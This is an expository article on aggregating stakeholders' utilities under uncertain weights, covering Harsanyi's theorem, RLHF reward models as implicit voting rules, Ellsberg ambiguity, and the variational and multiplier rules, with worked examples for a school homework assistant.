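# Aggregating Stakeholders' Utilities under Uncertain Weights: the Variational and Multiplier Rules

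## The problem of weighting several people's preferences

Preference aggregation is the task of turning several people's preferences into one ranking of options. Economists have long studied it as a question about social policy, and the developers of an AI system face it whenever the system serves people who want different things. The usual method gives each person a utility (a number for how much that person likes an outcome) and a weight (a number for how much that person counts), and ranks options by the weighted sum. This requires knowing the weights. The variational rule and its special case, the multiplier rule, are for developers who don't know them. For each possible set of weights, these rules add a penalty to an option's weighted sum, with higher penalties for less reasonable weights. The option's score is the lowest resulting total.

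Take a homework assistant that a school provides to its students. Three stakeholders, meaning people whose utility may count, have views on what it should do when a student pastes in a graded exercise. The student wants a full worked solution. The teacher wants the assistant to refuse, because she sets the exercise to find out what the class has understood. A parent wants hints that lead the student to the answer. The developer has to train one behaviour into the model and is unsure how much each of the three should count. She may be confident that the student should not have all the say and that the teacher should have some, and be unable to get any further than that. (Whether the parent is also a principal, someone on whose behalf the assistant acts, is a separate question.)

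### Utilities and their units

The standard way to put numbers on such preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s for choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a person can rank all lotteries consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and it does not change when one mixes the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison. Then there is a function U, the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

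U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ)

The parent's utility for the full solution, for example, comes from a question about gambles. Give her favourite outcome (hints) the value 1 and her least favourite (refusal) the value 0. Then ask at what chance of hints, with refusal otherwise, she would find the gamble exactly as good as the full solution for certain. If she answers 20 per cent, the full solution has utility 0.2. Suppose the developer puts such questions to all three people and obtains:

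| | Student | Teacher | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hints | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The choice of 0 and 1 was free, because the zero and unit of utility are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that the expected-utility formula still holds if one replaces U with aU + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

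### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The best-known argument for adding utilities up is a theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved from three assumptions. Each individual's preferences over lotteries obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. So do the preferences of the "social observer", whoever judges on behalf of the group; here that is the developer. And the observer respects unanimity, a condition that economists call the Pareto principle: if everybody is indifferent between two lotteries then so is she, and if some people prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, she prefers the first. It follows that her own utility W is a weighted sum of theirs, with positive weights, plus a constant:

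W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

If two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer is too. Her W can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages each person's expected utility and also averages W. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

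So a developer who gambles consistently and respects unanimity must use a weighted sum, but she does not yet have the weights. Say she gives the student 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, and scores the full solution. Then she restates the student's utilities on a scale from 0 to 2 and halves his weight:

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64

0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64

The scores of hints and refusal also stay the same. If she divides the new weights by their total so that they sum to 1, they become about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29, and the ranking still does not change. Nobody can say whether the student counts for 60 per cent or 43 per cent until the units are fixed. However, changing the units without changing the weights can reverse a decision. With equal weights, hints win under the utilities in the table, but the full solution wins if the student's utilities are put on a scale from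 0 to 10.

Fixing the units does not determine the weights, because a weighted sum with any positive weights satisfies all three of Harsanyi's assumptions. With 0.6 on the student and 0.2 on each of the others, the full solution comes first, at 0.64 against 0.54 for hints. With 0.6 on the teacher, refusal comes first, at 0.60 against 0.58. With 0.6 on the parent, hints come first by a wide margin. Mongin and Pivato credit Harsanyi with recognising in 1955 that each observer would have her own weighting, and they regret that he later dropped the point and picked utility functions that make the weights equal.

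The economist Amartya Sen objected instead to the step from this formula to utilitarianism. The cube of a positive utility function ranks lotteries exactly as the function itself does, so a person's choices don't establish U as the measure of how well off she is. The parent's 0.2 might reflect her dislike of gambling as much as her opinion of worked solutions. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position that seems right. They hold that Sen showed only that these utilities need not measure welfare, not that they cannot, and that further axioms can link the two. Either way, the weighted sum remains a way of ranking options, but it may not add up anyone's wellbeing.

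The theorem requires everybody to share the same probabilities, which limits its use in practice. The teacher may think worked solutions will probably ruin the student's exam, and the student may think they probably will not. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people have different utilities but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options, the observer can respect unanimity only if the two people's probabilities are identical. His proof assumes that they and the observer each form their own probabilities in the standard way. The developer therefore has to settle on one set of probabilities before she adds up the utilities.

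### Normalised utilities

The simplest way to fix the units is 0–1 normalisation, which rescales each person's utility so that their best feasible outcome gets 1 and their worst gets 0, as in the table. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these normalised utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms, which no rule for combining rankings can satisfy together in their original form.

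Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another by the difference between that person's normalised utilities for the two. Under their axiom, society should be indifferent when only two people care about a choice and they want opposite things with equal strength. Suppose the student gains d and the teacher loses d. Indifference means w_S·d − w_T·d = 0, where w_S and w_T are their weights, so the weights must be equal. The same argument works for every pair, provided people's preferences differ enough for such cases to exist.

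Karni and Weymark call it "a normative judgment" that a move from worst to best counts the same for everyone. A developer who thinks that responsibility for a class entitles the teacher to more than a third of the say will reject that judgment. She can keep the normalised utilities and set unequal weights, which is still relative utilitarianism in a broad sense. But she then has to find the weights herself, and any problems with the normalisation remain.

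### Weights that nobody chose

Developers of language models already aggregate preferences, mostly without deliberately choosing how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward model, a scoring function that predicts which response an annotator will prefer, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this practice as a form of voting. The usual method treats annotators as interchangeable, so it counts their disagreements as noise around one shared judgement.

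The standard reward model, Bradley–Terry, sets the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z at σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. Halpern and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a free choice of reward for each response, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This is because the best fit matches each response's predicted average win rate to its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the reward.

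For the homework assistant, if equal numbers of annotators share the views of the student, the teacher and the parent, hints beat each alternative two times in three and score 0.67, while the full solution scores 0.5 and refusal 0.33. If instead 60 per cent of the annotators think like the student and 20 per cent like each of the others, the full solution rises to 0.7, hints fall to 0.6, and the trained assistant hands out answers. Whoever recruited the annotators changed the outcome just as a weight would have, although nobody set one. Rawat (2026) likewise argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that models trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimise an implicit aggregation rule, which should not be mistaken for society's preferences. Preprocessing also affects the ranking. Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority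 verdict, and responses are then ranked by how many of these pairwise contests they win.

Shares of an annotator pool are still a poor substitute for weights on utilities, because a comparison records which response an annotator prefers but gives little information about how strongly. Suppose six annotators in ten prefer y to z by 0.1 and the other four prefer z by 0.9. If each picks their favourite, y wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, although z is ahead by 3.0 in total utility. If all ten margins were equal, the comparisons would be the same, but y would have the higher total utility. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that unless the probability of choosing a response increases linearly with its utility advantage, populations with different total utilities can produce identical comparisons.

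When the reward has to be a linear function of fixed features of the response, the fitted model can also violate unanimity, ranking one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. Every standard voting rule satisfies unanimity. Full agreement is rare in practice, so the violation is more useful for judging the method than for predicting its results.

### Unknown probabilities

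A developer who wants to set the weights openly still does not know what they should be. Decision theorists have studied a closely related problem, in which a person must choose without knowing the probabilities. Their reference point is a thought experiment from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). It challenges Leonard Savage's theory, in which a rational person acts as if she had a definite probability for every event.

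Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred Urn II whether the winning colour was red or black. If they were choosing the urn they thought more likely to win, they must have thought red likelier from Urn II than from Urn I, and black likelier too. But the probabilities of red and black sum to 1 for each urn, so adding the two inequalities gives 1 > 1, which means no assignment of probabilities fits these choices.

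Ellsberg tried his examples on economists and decision theorists at seminars and gave them time to reconsider. Some went back to Savage's axioms, but others kept their choices. Moscati (2024) reports in *Ellsberg 1961* that Savage himself was among the latter when Ellsberg last tested him. The sample was informal, but later laboratory experiments found the same pattern often and systematically. It is now usually called ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose value depends less on probabilities one cannot determine. Ellsberg did not like the label. A minority of his subjects preferred the urn with unknown proportions, and he thought them no less reasonable.

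His own rule scores an option by ρ × (expected utility under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility under any distribution one considers possible), where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the confidence in the estimate. If the prize has utility 100, a bet on Urn II scores 50. A bet on Urn I scores 50ρ, because the urn might contain no ball of the right colour, which makes its lowest expected utility 0. The bet on Urn I is therefore worse whenever ρ is below 1.

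Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case part an axiomatic basis in 1989. In their model, maxmin expected utility, the decision maker has a set C of probability distributions and scores each option f by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s)·u(f(s))

Here s is a state of the world, such as the colour of the ball drawn. If C contains every proportion of red from 30 to 70 per cent, a bet on either colour is worth 30 from Urn I and 50 from Urn II, so the majority's choices make sense.

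### From states of the world to people

Now let the index run over people. In place of a probability distribution there is a weight vector μ, a list of non-negative numbers, one per stakeholder, that sum to 1. In place of the payoff in each state there is the utility of each person:

V(f) = min over μ in C of Σᵢ μᵢ·uᵢ(f)

Suppose the developer is sure only that each of the three stakeholders should have a weight of at least 0.2. The worst admissible weights for an option then put 0.6 on whoever likes it least. The full solution scores 0.24, hints 0.54 and refusal 0.20. Hints score highest, even though the full solution would win under some weights in C, the set of admissible weights, and refusal would win under others. If C contains every weight vector, an option's score is the utility of the worst-off person, which is the maximin rule.

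Harsanyi had already linked weights to probabilities in a thought experiment about an observer who judges society without knowing which member she will be. If she gives herself an equal chance of being each of n people, her expected utility is the average of theirs, and each weight 1/n is a probability. The philosopher John Rawls denied that such ignorance justifies any probabilities, and argued for maximin. In Ellsberg's terms, Harsanyi's observer draws from the known urn and Rawls's from the unknown one. Mongin and Pivato describe an intermediate rule, by Gajdos and Kandil, that averages the minimum and the sum of utilities, much as Ellsberg averaged a worst case and an estimate.

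The same formula applies when people replace states, but its meaning changes. Drawing a ball from the urn produces only the payoff for that ball's colour, whereas the assistant's action affects the student, the teacher and the parent together. A weighted sum is the same under every weight vector only when everybody's utility is equal, so a developer who dislikes depending on unknown weights will favour options that give people similar utilities. An onlooker could not tell from her choices alone whether she was being cautious or cared about equality. The owner of Urn I can resolve the uncertainty by tipping out the balls and counting them, but if people disagree about the right weights, the developer cannot settle the question by surveying them.

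The units of utility also matter in a new way, because the assistant combines different people's utilities, whereas a gambler's payoffs are all on her own scale. Doubling the student's utilities changes the worst weights for hints from ones that favour the student to ones that favour the teacher. In a plain weighted sum, the developer could undo the doubling by halving the student's weight, but here she would have to redraw the whole set C.

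A minimum weight of 0.2 allows a weight vector that gives the parent exactly 0.2 but excludes one that gives her 0.19, and few developers could justify that cut-off. A penalty that rises gradually as the weights become less reasonable makes a cut-off unnecessary.

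## How the variational rule works

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, worked out what such a penalty looks like for someone who does not know the probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker takes some probability distributions into account and ignores the rest. In the 2006 model she takes every distribution p into account, but adds a penalty c(p) to the expected utility before she looks for the lowest value:

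V(f) = min over p of [Σₛ p(s)·u(f(s)) + c(p)]

The function u represents her attitude to risk, and c her attitude to ambiguity.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, put people in the place of states of the world. Their main subject is a class of rules that take the lowest weighted sum of normalised utilities over a set of weight vectors, but they also derive a more general rule with a penalty. This is the variational rule:

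W(f) = min over μ of [Σᵢ μᵢ·Uᵢ(f) + φ(μ)]

Here Uᵢ(f) is person i's expected utility from option f after 0–1 normalisation, and μ can be any weight vector. The penalty φ is never negative and is 0 for at least one weight vector.

The expression in brackets gives one total for each weight vector, and the developer picks the option whose lowest total is highest.

The penalty φ(μ) raises an option's total under unreasonable weights. This makes those weights less likely to determine the option's score, because the score is the lowest total over all the weight vectors. The rule works as if an opponent chose the weights to make the weighted sum plus the penalty as low as possible. The opponent would choose far-fetched weights over more reasonable ones only if they lowered the weighted sum by more than they raised the penalty.

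### A worked example

Suppose the developer is choosing between two policies for an assistant with three stakeholders, A, B and C. Policy P suits A and B very well but C badly. Policy Q is acceptable to all three.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Policy Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Her best guess is that the three should count equally. For a penalty she takes the squared distance from equal weights, which is easy to calculate with:

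φ(μ) = (μ_A − 1/3)² + (μ_B − 1/3)² + (μ_C − 1/3)²

Here are the totals for P at three of the possible weight vectors:

| Weights on A, B, C | Weighted sum | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.633 |
| 0.2, 0.25, 0.55 | 0.490 | 0.072 | 0.562 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.867 |

The weight vector in the middle row gives P its lowest total, so P scores 0.562. Putting all the weight on C would cut the weighted sum to 0.2, but the penalty would more than cancel the reduction. Q's utilities are so close together that changing the weights hardly affects its weighted sum. Its minimising weights are 0.325, 0.325 and 0.35, and it scores 0.583. The developer therefore chooses Q, although P has the higher weighted sum at equal weights, 0.633 to 0.583.

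Calculus shows that each person's minimising weight is 1/3 plus half the amount by which that person's utility falls below the average. Under P, C is 0.433 below the average, so C's weight rises by 0.217, to 0.55. The score is then the average utility minus a deduction for inequality, which is a quarter of the sum of squared deviations from the average. Both formulas hold as long as no weight comes out negative. If the developer doubles the penalty, the deduction halves, and P beats Q by 0.598 to 0.583. The choice switches from Q to P when she multiplies the penalty by about 1.4.

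### Special cases

Three familiar rules are variational rules whose penalty is either 0 or infinity. An infinite penalty excludes a weight vector from consideration.

If φ is 0 at equal weights and infinite everywhere else, only one total is finite, and the score is an ordinary weighted sum. With 0–1 normalised utilities this is relative utilitarianism. If φ is 0 on a set of weight vectors and infinite outside it, the score is the lowest weighted sum over the set. Say the set contains all vectors that give each person between 0.2 and 0.5. The lowest sum for P then puts 0.5 on C, 0.3 on B and 0.2 on A:

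0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.52

For Q, the lowest sum also occurs when the weight on C is 0.5, and it is 0.575 however the remaining weight is divided between A and B. If φ is 0 everywhere, the rule is maximin.

| Penalty | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at equal weights, infinite elsewhere | 0.633 | 0.583 | P |
| Squared distance from equal weights | 0.562 | 0.583 | Q |
| 0 for weights from 0.2 to 0.5, infinite elsewhere | 0.520 | 0.575 | Q |
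| 0 everywhere | 0.200 | 0.550 | Q |

Lowering the penalty at any weight vector never raises an option's score. With no penalty, the score equals the utility of the worst-off person, so it can never be below that. It is also never above the weighted sum at a vector where the penalty is 0, since that sum is one of the totals. Where the score falls between these limits depends on φ. The multiplier rule, whose penalty is θ times the relative entropy between the weights and the reference weights, covers the whole range as θ varies.

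### Properties of the score

Every variational rule is monotone, meaning that an option's score cannot fall when somebody's utility from it rises. The weights are never negative, so each weighted sum rises or stays the same, and so does the minimum. But the score can stay the same even when somebody gains. Under maximin, P still scores 0.2 if A's utility goes from 0.9 to 1, so the developer would be indifferent to a change that helps A and hurts nobody. This indifference violates Harsanyi's version of the Pareto principle, and guaranteeing everybody a minimum weight prevents it.

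If everyone gains the same amount, the score rises by exactly that amount, because the weights sum to 1. Adding 0.1 to every utility in the table adds 0.1 to both policies' scores and leaves their ranking unchanged. An option that gives everyone utility t therefore scores t, so P's score of 0.562 means that the developer finds P exactly as good as an option that gives A, B and C 0.562 each. Together with monotonicity, this equal-gain property also limits the effect of measurement error on the score. If no utility estimate is off by more than 0.05, the score is off by at most 0.05.

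The score is also concave in the utilities, so mixing two options never gives a score below the average of their scores. If the developer tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, the expected utilities are 0.75, 0.7 and 0.375, and with the squared penalty the coin toss scores 0.588, which is more than P or Q scores alone. The score cannot be below the average because the mixture's total at its minimising weights is the average of the totals for P and Q at those weights, and neither of these can be lower than that policy's own minimum. With a fixed weighted sum, the mixture scores exactly the average, so a coin toss never scores higher than the better of the two options.

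Multiplying all the utilities by the same number, however, can change the ranking. Suppose a budget cut has an even chance of cancelling whichever policy the developer picks, leaving everybody with 0. All the expected utilities then halve. With the squared penalty, P now scores 0.299 and Q 0.292, so the developer switches from Q to P. Unequal weights lower P's weighted sum by only half as much as before, but their penalty is the same, so the minimum occurs closer to equal weights. The switch would also happen if cancellation gave everybody 1 instead of 0, since this adds 0.5 to both scores. It cannot happen in the three special cases, where every penalty is 0 or infinite, so halving the utilities halves the scores.

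One defense of the switch is that inequality matters less when less is at stake. The switch also shows that φ is measured in units of utility, so a developer who rescales the utilities has to rescale the penalty by the same factor to keep the same rule.

### Minimising weights as marginal weights

When one person's utility from an option changes slightly, the option's score changes by about that amount times the person's minimising weight. At P, with the squared penalty, the minimising weights for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.55. If C's utility rises by 0.01, P's score rises by about 0.0055. The same increase for A adds about 0.002. The minimising weights also move a little when the utilities change, but small movements near a minimum have almost no effect on the total, a result economists call the envelope theorem.

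So at P the developer should accept a small change that gives C one point if A loses less than 0.55/0.2 = 2.75 points. At Q, where the weights are almost equal, she should accept a loss to A of no more than about 1.08 points for the same gain. The rule has no single exchange rate between A and C, because a gain to C counts for more the worse off C is compared with the others.

Sometimes several weight vectors tie for the minimum. With weights between 0.2 and 0.5, Q's minimum puts 0.5 on C. Because A and B both have utility 0.6, they can split the other 0.5 in any way that gives each at least 0.2. If A's utility rises slightly, the minimum gives A a weight of 0.2, and if it falls slightly, a weight of 0.3. A slight loss to A therefore counts one and a half times as much as an equal gain.

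Minimising weights also help compare options that are far apart. Another option's score cannot be higher than its total at P's minimising weights, so an option whose weighted sum at those weights is lower than P's must score lower than P. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) discusses the equivalent for probabilities under the name of local beliefs. These are probabilities that would justify the decision maker's preferences at a given option if she maximised expected utility.

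However, the chosen option need not have the highest weighted sum at its own minimising weights. At Q's minimising weights, P's weighted sum is 0.623 and Q's is 0.583, yet Q has the higher score. This happens because the developer could choose only P or Q. Since P has the higher sum at Q's weights, she could improve on Q by sometimes using P instead. If she allows lotteries, the best one uses P about 33 per cent of the time and scores 0.589. The minimising weights for that lottery are roughly 0.284, 0.301 and 0.415, and at these weights P and Q have equal weighted sums. So with lotteries allowed, her choice is also optimal for one fixed weight vector. But she could not have identified the best lottery from this vector alone, because every lottery between P and Q has the same weighted sum at those weights.

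### Why the penalty is convex

The penalty has to be convex, which means that the penalty for the average of two weight vectors is at most the average of their penalties. In the 2006 theorem, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues restate it, c must be convex too. (It must also satisfy a weak continuity condition, which ensures that a lowest total exists.)

Suppose the penalty had a bump, so that the vector halfway between two others had a penalty above the average of theirs. An option's weighted sum at the halfway vector is the average of its weighted sums at the other two, so its total there would be higher than the average of the other two totals, and therefore higher than at least one of them. This holds for every option, so the halfway vector could never be the minimum. The developer could lower that vector's penalty to the average of the other two without changing any score. Requiring convexity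 therefore doesn't rule out any way of ranking options.

A concave penalty bulges upwards everywhere, so the same argument rules out every weight vector that is a mixture of others. Only the vectors that put all the weight on one person remain, and the score becomes the lowest value of Uᵢ + φᵢ, where φᵢ is the penalty for giving all the weight to person i. If the developer also sets the penalty to 0 at equal weights, all three φᵢ must be 0, because none of them is negative and concavity requires the penalty at equal weights to be at least their average. The rule then reduces to maximin, under which P scores 0.2, even though the developer started from the judgement that everyone should count equally.

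In the second version of their paper, which they have since revised, Kurata and Nakamura call the penalty "concave" when they state the theorem. This is a slip, because the penalty they construct in the proof is convex.

### What choices reveal about the penalty

Different penalties can lead to the same choices. On a 0–1 scale, no weighted sum is below 0, so a weight vector with a penalty above 1 has a total above 1 for every option. Some vector always has a penalty of 0, and its total is at most 1, so the vector with the higher penalty can never give the minimum. The developer would therefore make the same choices whether that penalty was 1.2 or infinite.

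Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe all the convex penalties that produce the same preferences, working with probabilities rather than weights. There is a smallest and a largest such penalty, and any convex penalty between them that meets the same continuity condition also produces those preferences. When utilities lie in a bounded range, the smallest penalty never exceeds the length of that range, which here is 1.

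The scores determine the smallest possible penalty for each weight vector. An option's score cannot exceed its weighted sum plus the penalty at any vector, so the penalty must be at least the score minus the weighted sum. The largest of these differences across all options is the smallest possible penalty. For example, the squared penalty is 0.667 at the vector that puts all the weight on C. The option that gives A and B utility 1 and C utility 0 has a score of 0.5 and a weighted sum of 0 at this vector, and no option gives a larger difference. The developer could therefore lower the penalty there to 0.5 or raise it to infinity without changing how she ranks any options with utilities between 0 and 1. For these options, the minimum never gives anyone a weight above 2/3, so she can change the penalties on vectors that do, as long as she doesn't set them below their smallest possible values.

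This can mislead a developer who designs a penalty by intuition. She might naturally set the penalty for μ equal to the share of weight that must move to get from equal weights to μ. Giving all the weight to C means moving A's third and B's third, so the penalty is 0.667, and smaller changes have proportionately smaller penalties. The resulting rule is plain relative utilitarianism, even though the penalty seems to express gradual doubt about the weights. No two utilities differ by more than 1, so moving a share of weight from one person to another lowers the weighted sum by at most that share. The minimum is therefore always at equal weights (sometimes in a tie). If she halves the penalty, the rule does become cautious. P's score drops to 0.533 while Q's stays at 0.583, so she picks Q.

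The penalty is less ambiguous where it affects choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that all penalties between the smallest and the largest agree on every distribution that is minimising for some option, leaving aside options that reach the ends of the utility scale. Applied to weights, this result fixes the penalty at P's minimising weights at 0.072. They also identify the smallest closed convex set that contains all the distributions the minimum needs, and the decision maker can ignore everything outside it. If utilities had no upper or no lower limit, preferences would determine the whole penalty, because some options would have stakes large enough for even the most far-fetched weights to affect choices. 0–1 normalisation excludes such options.

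## The multiplier rule and its relative-entropy penalty

A developer who adopts the variational rule still has to choose a penalty for every possible weight vector. Under the multiplier rule, she chooses only the reference weights q, which are her best guess at the right weights, and a number θ that represents how much she trusts them.

The formula comes from macroeconomics. In 2001 Hansen and Sargent, in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, considered a decision maker who has one fully specified model of the economy and suspects that it is somewhat wrong, without being able to say how. Their criterion is

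V(f) = min over p of [Σₛ p(s)·u(f(s)) + θ·R(p‖q)]

where q is the probability distribution that her model implies and R(p‖q) is the relative entropy of p with respect to q. With people in place of states, this becomes the multiplier rule:

W(f) = min over μ of [Σᵢ μᵢ·Uᵢ(f) + θ·R(μ‖q)], with R(μ‖q) = Σᵢ μᵢ·log(μᵢ/qᵢ)

The logarithm is natural, and a person with μᵢ = 0 adds nothing to R. If μ gives weight to somebody whose reference weight is 0, R is infinite. R is 0 when μ equals q, positive otherwise, and convex, so θR meets the conditions for a penalty. With three people and equal reference weights, R is 0.101 at the weights 0.2, 0.25 and 0.55. It is 0.405 if two people have half the weight each, and 1.099 if one person has all the weight.

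In statistics, R(p‖q) is the average log-likelihood ratio between p and q when the data come from p. When it is low, p and q are hard to distinguish using data. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) uses it for this reason, so that the decision maker guards against models she could not have ruled out from a limited record. Nobody draws data from a vector of stakeholder weights, so this argument does not apply here. The case for relative entropy must instead rest on how the resulting rule behaves.

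### The closed form

Finding the minimum takes a few lines of calculus. The weights must sum to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint:

L = Σᵢ μᵢUᵢ + θ Σᵢ μᵢ log(μᵢ/qᵢ) + λ(1 − Σᵢ μᵢ)

Setting the derivative with respect to μᵢ to 0 gives

Uᵢ + θ log(μᵢ/qᵢ) + θ − λ = 0

so μᵢ equals qᵢ·exp(−Uᵢ/θ) times a factor that is the same for everybody. The factor has to make the weights sum to 1. Writing Z for Σⱼ qⱼ·exp(−Uⱼ/θ), the minimising weights are

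μᵢ* = qᵢ·exp(−Uᵢ/θ) / Z

To get the score, substitute these back in. Since log(μᵢ*/qᵢ) = −Uᵢ/θ − log Z, the penalty is −Σᵢ μᵢ*Uᵢ − θ log Z. The first part cancels the weighted sum, which leaves

W(f) = −θ log Σᵢ qᵢ·exp(−Uᵢ(f)/θ)

The same algebra shows that the total at any other weight vector μ is W(f) + θ·R(μ‖μ*). Relative entropy is never negative, so μ* gives the lowest total. The developer can therefore score an option without searching over weights. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, calls the corresponding formula for probabilities critical to the analysis and applications of the criterion.

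### From a fixed weighted sum to maximin

Take policies P and Q again, where P gives A, B and C utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55. With equal reference weights, the scores are:

| θ | P | Q | Minimising weights on P | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.621 | 0.583 | 0.31, 0.32, 0.37 | P |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.49 | Q, by 0.00003 |
| 0.25 | 0.439 | 0.582 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.87 | Q |

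As θ goes to infinity, the penalty for any departure from the reference weights grows without bound, and the score approaches the fixed weighted sum Σᵢ qᵢUᵢ. For large but finite θ, the score is roughly that sum minus the variance of the utilities divided by 2θ. At θ = 4, this approximation gives 0.621 for P, which is correct to three decimals.

As θ goes to 0, the largest exponential dominates the sum, and it belongs to whoever is worst off. The score can't be below the lowest utility. It also can't exceed Uₖ + θ log(1/qₖ) for any person k, because one of the totals puts all the weight on k. When k is the worst-off person, these two bounds converge as θ shrinks. The limiting rule is maximin, but only over people with positive reference weight. If the developer sets q to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, P scores at least 0.8 however small θ is, because C's utility of 0.2 doesn't affect the score.

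Giving a stakeholder a small positive reference weight has a very different effect from giving them none. Suppose she gives A and B 0.475 each and C 0.05. At θ = 0.25, C's minimising weight for P is 0.41, eight times its reference weight, and P scores 0.726, compared with a plain weighted sum of 0.818. She would still choose P, which scores well above Q's 0.597, but she could no longer neglect C when comparing P with small variations on it.

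For anyone who has to choose θ, the ratio of two people's minimising weights may be the most helpful quantity:

μ_C*/μ_A* = (q_C/q_A)·exp((U_A − U_C)/θ)

With equal reference weights, C counts twice as much as A at the margin when C is worse off by θ log 2, or about 0.69θ. Each additional θ log 2 doubles the ratio. Under P, C is 0.7 worse off than A, so a small gain for C is worth about 1.2 times as much as the same gain for A at θ = 4, twice as much at θ = 1, and over 16 times as much at θ = 0.25. A developer who thinks someone 0.35 worse off should count twice as much would set θ to about 0.5.

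### The same ranking from fixed weights

Since W is an increasing function of −Z, the multiplier rule ranks options exactly as the following sum does:

Σᵢ qᵢ·(−exp(−Uᵢ/θ))

The rule is defined by a minimum over all weight vectors, but it ranks options the same way as this sum, which fixes the weights at q and applies the same concave function to each person's utility. At θ = 1 the sum is −0.55821 for P and −0.55819 for Q, which reproduces the near tie. The sum preserves the ranking but not the score's units, so an option that gives everybody t no longer gets the value t.

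Strzalecki states this for probabilities in Observation 1 of his paper. If the objects of choice are bets on states of the world, without lotteries among the prizes, anyone with multiplier preferences behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is −exp(−u/θ). In his example, one gambler has the utility function −exp(−x) for an amount of money x and trusts her probabilities completely. Another values money linearly and distrusts the same probabilities, with θ = 1. They make identical choices among all such bets, so an observer could not tell which of them was averse to risk and which to ambiguity. When the rule is applied to weights, the same equivalence means that a developer's caution cannot be told apart from a concern for equality by the corresponding choices.

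Welfare economists arrived at the exponential sum without any uncertain weights. With equal weights it is the Kolm–Pollak social welfare function, which Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, write as the sum of −exp(−αy) over people's incomes y, where α, their coefficient of inequality aversion, is 1/θ. The function goes back to Serge-Christophe Kolm's 1976 work on measuring inequality. Kolm mentioned French trade unionists who felt that equal percentage rises in pay made inequality within their industry worse. On that view, inequality depends on the absolute gaps between people's incomes, so it should stay the same when everyone gains the same amount. The multiplier score has this property, as does every variational score.

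The multiplier rule is also an instance of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, describe a social welfare function for this view that applies a concave transformation to each person's wellbeing and sums the results. Lumer, in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, argues that exponential functions model prioritarian intuitions especially well. The multiplier rule applies its exponential to normalised expected utilities, so the comparison holds only to the extent that those utilities measure wellbeing.

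### How much one person can lose

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a thought experiment that makes a given α easier to judge. Ana and Ben have the same income y, and Ben's income can then rise without limit. How much can Ana lose before the change makes society worse off?

Under the Kolm–Pollak function, Ben's term −exp(−αy₂) approaches 0 as his income y₂ grows. For total welfare to stay the same in the limit, Ana's term must equal the sum of the two original terms, so exp(−αy₁) = 2·exp(−αy) and her income y₁ is y − (log 2)/α. Under the multiplier rule, where θ = 1/α, no gain to Ben can justify taking more than θ log 2 from Ana, whereas a plain sum would allow any loss to Ana if Ben gained enough.

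On a 0–1 scale, Ben's gain is limited too. If both start at 0.5 and Ben goes to 1, Ana can lose up to 0.5 under a plain sum, 0.33 at θ = 1 and 0.16 at θ = 0.25. At θ = 1 the cap on Ana's loss is 0.69, which is more than the 0.5 she starts with, so the cap alone does not protect her.

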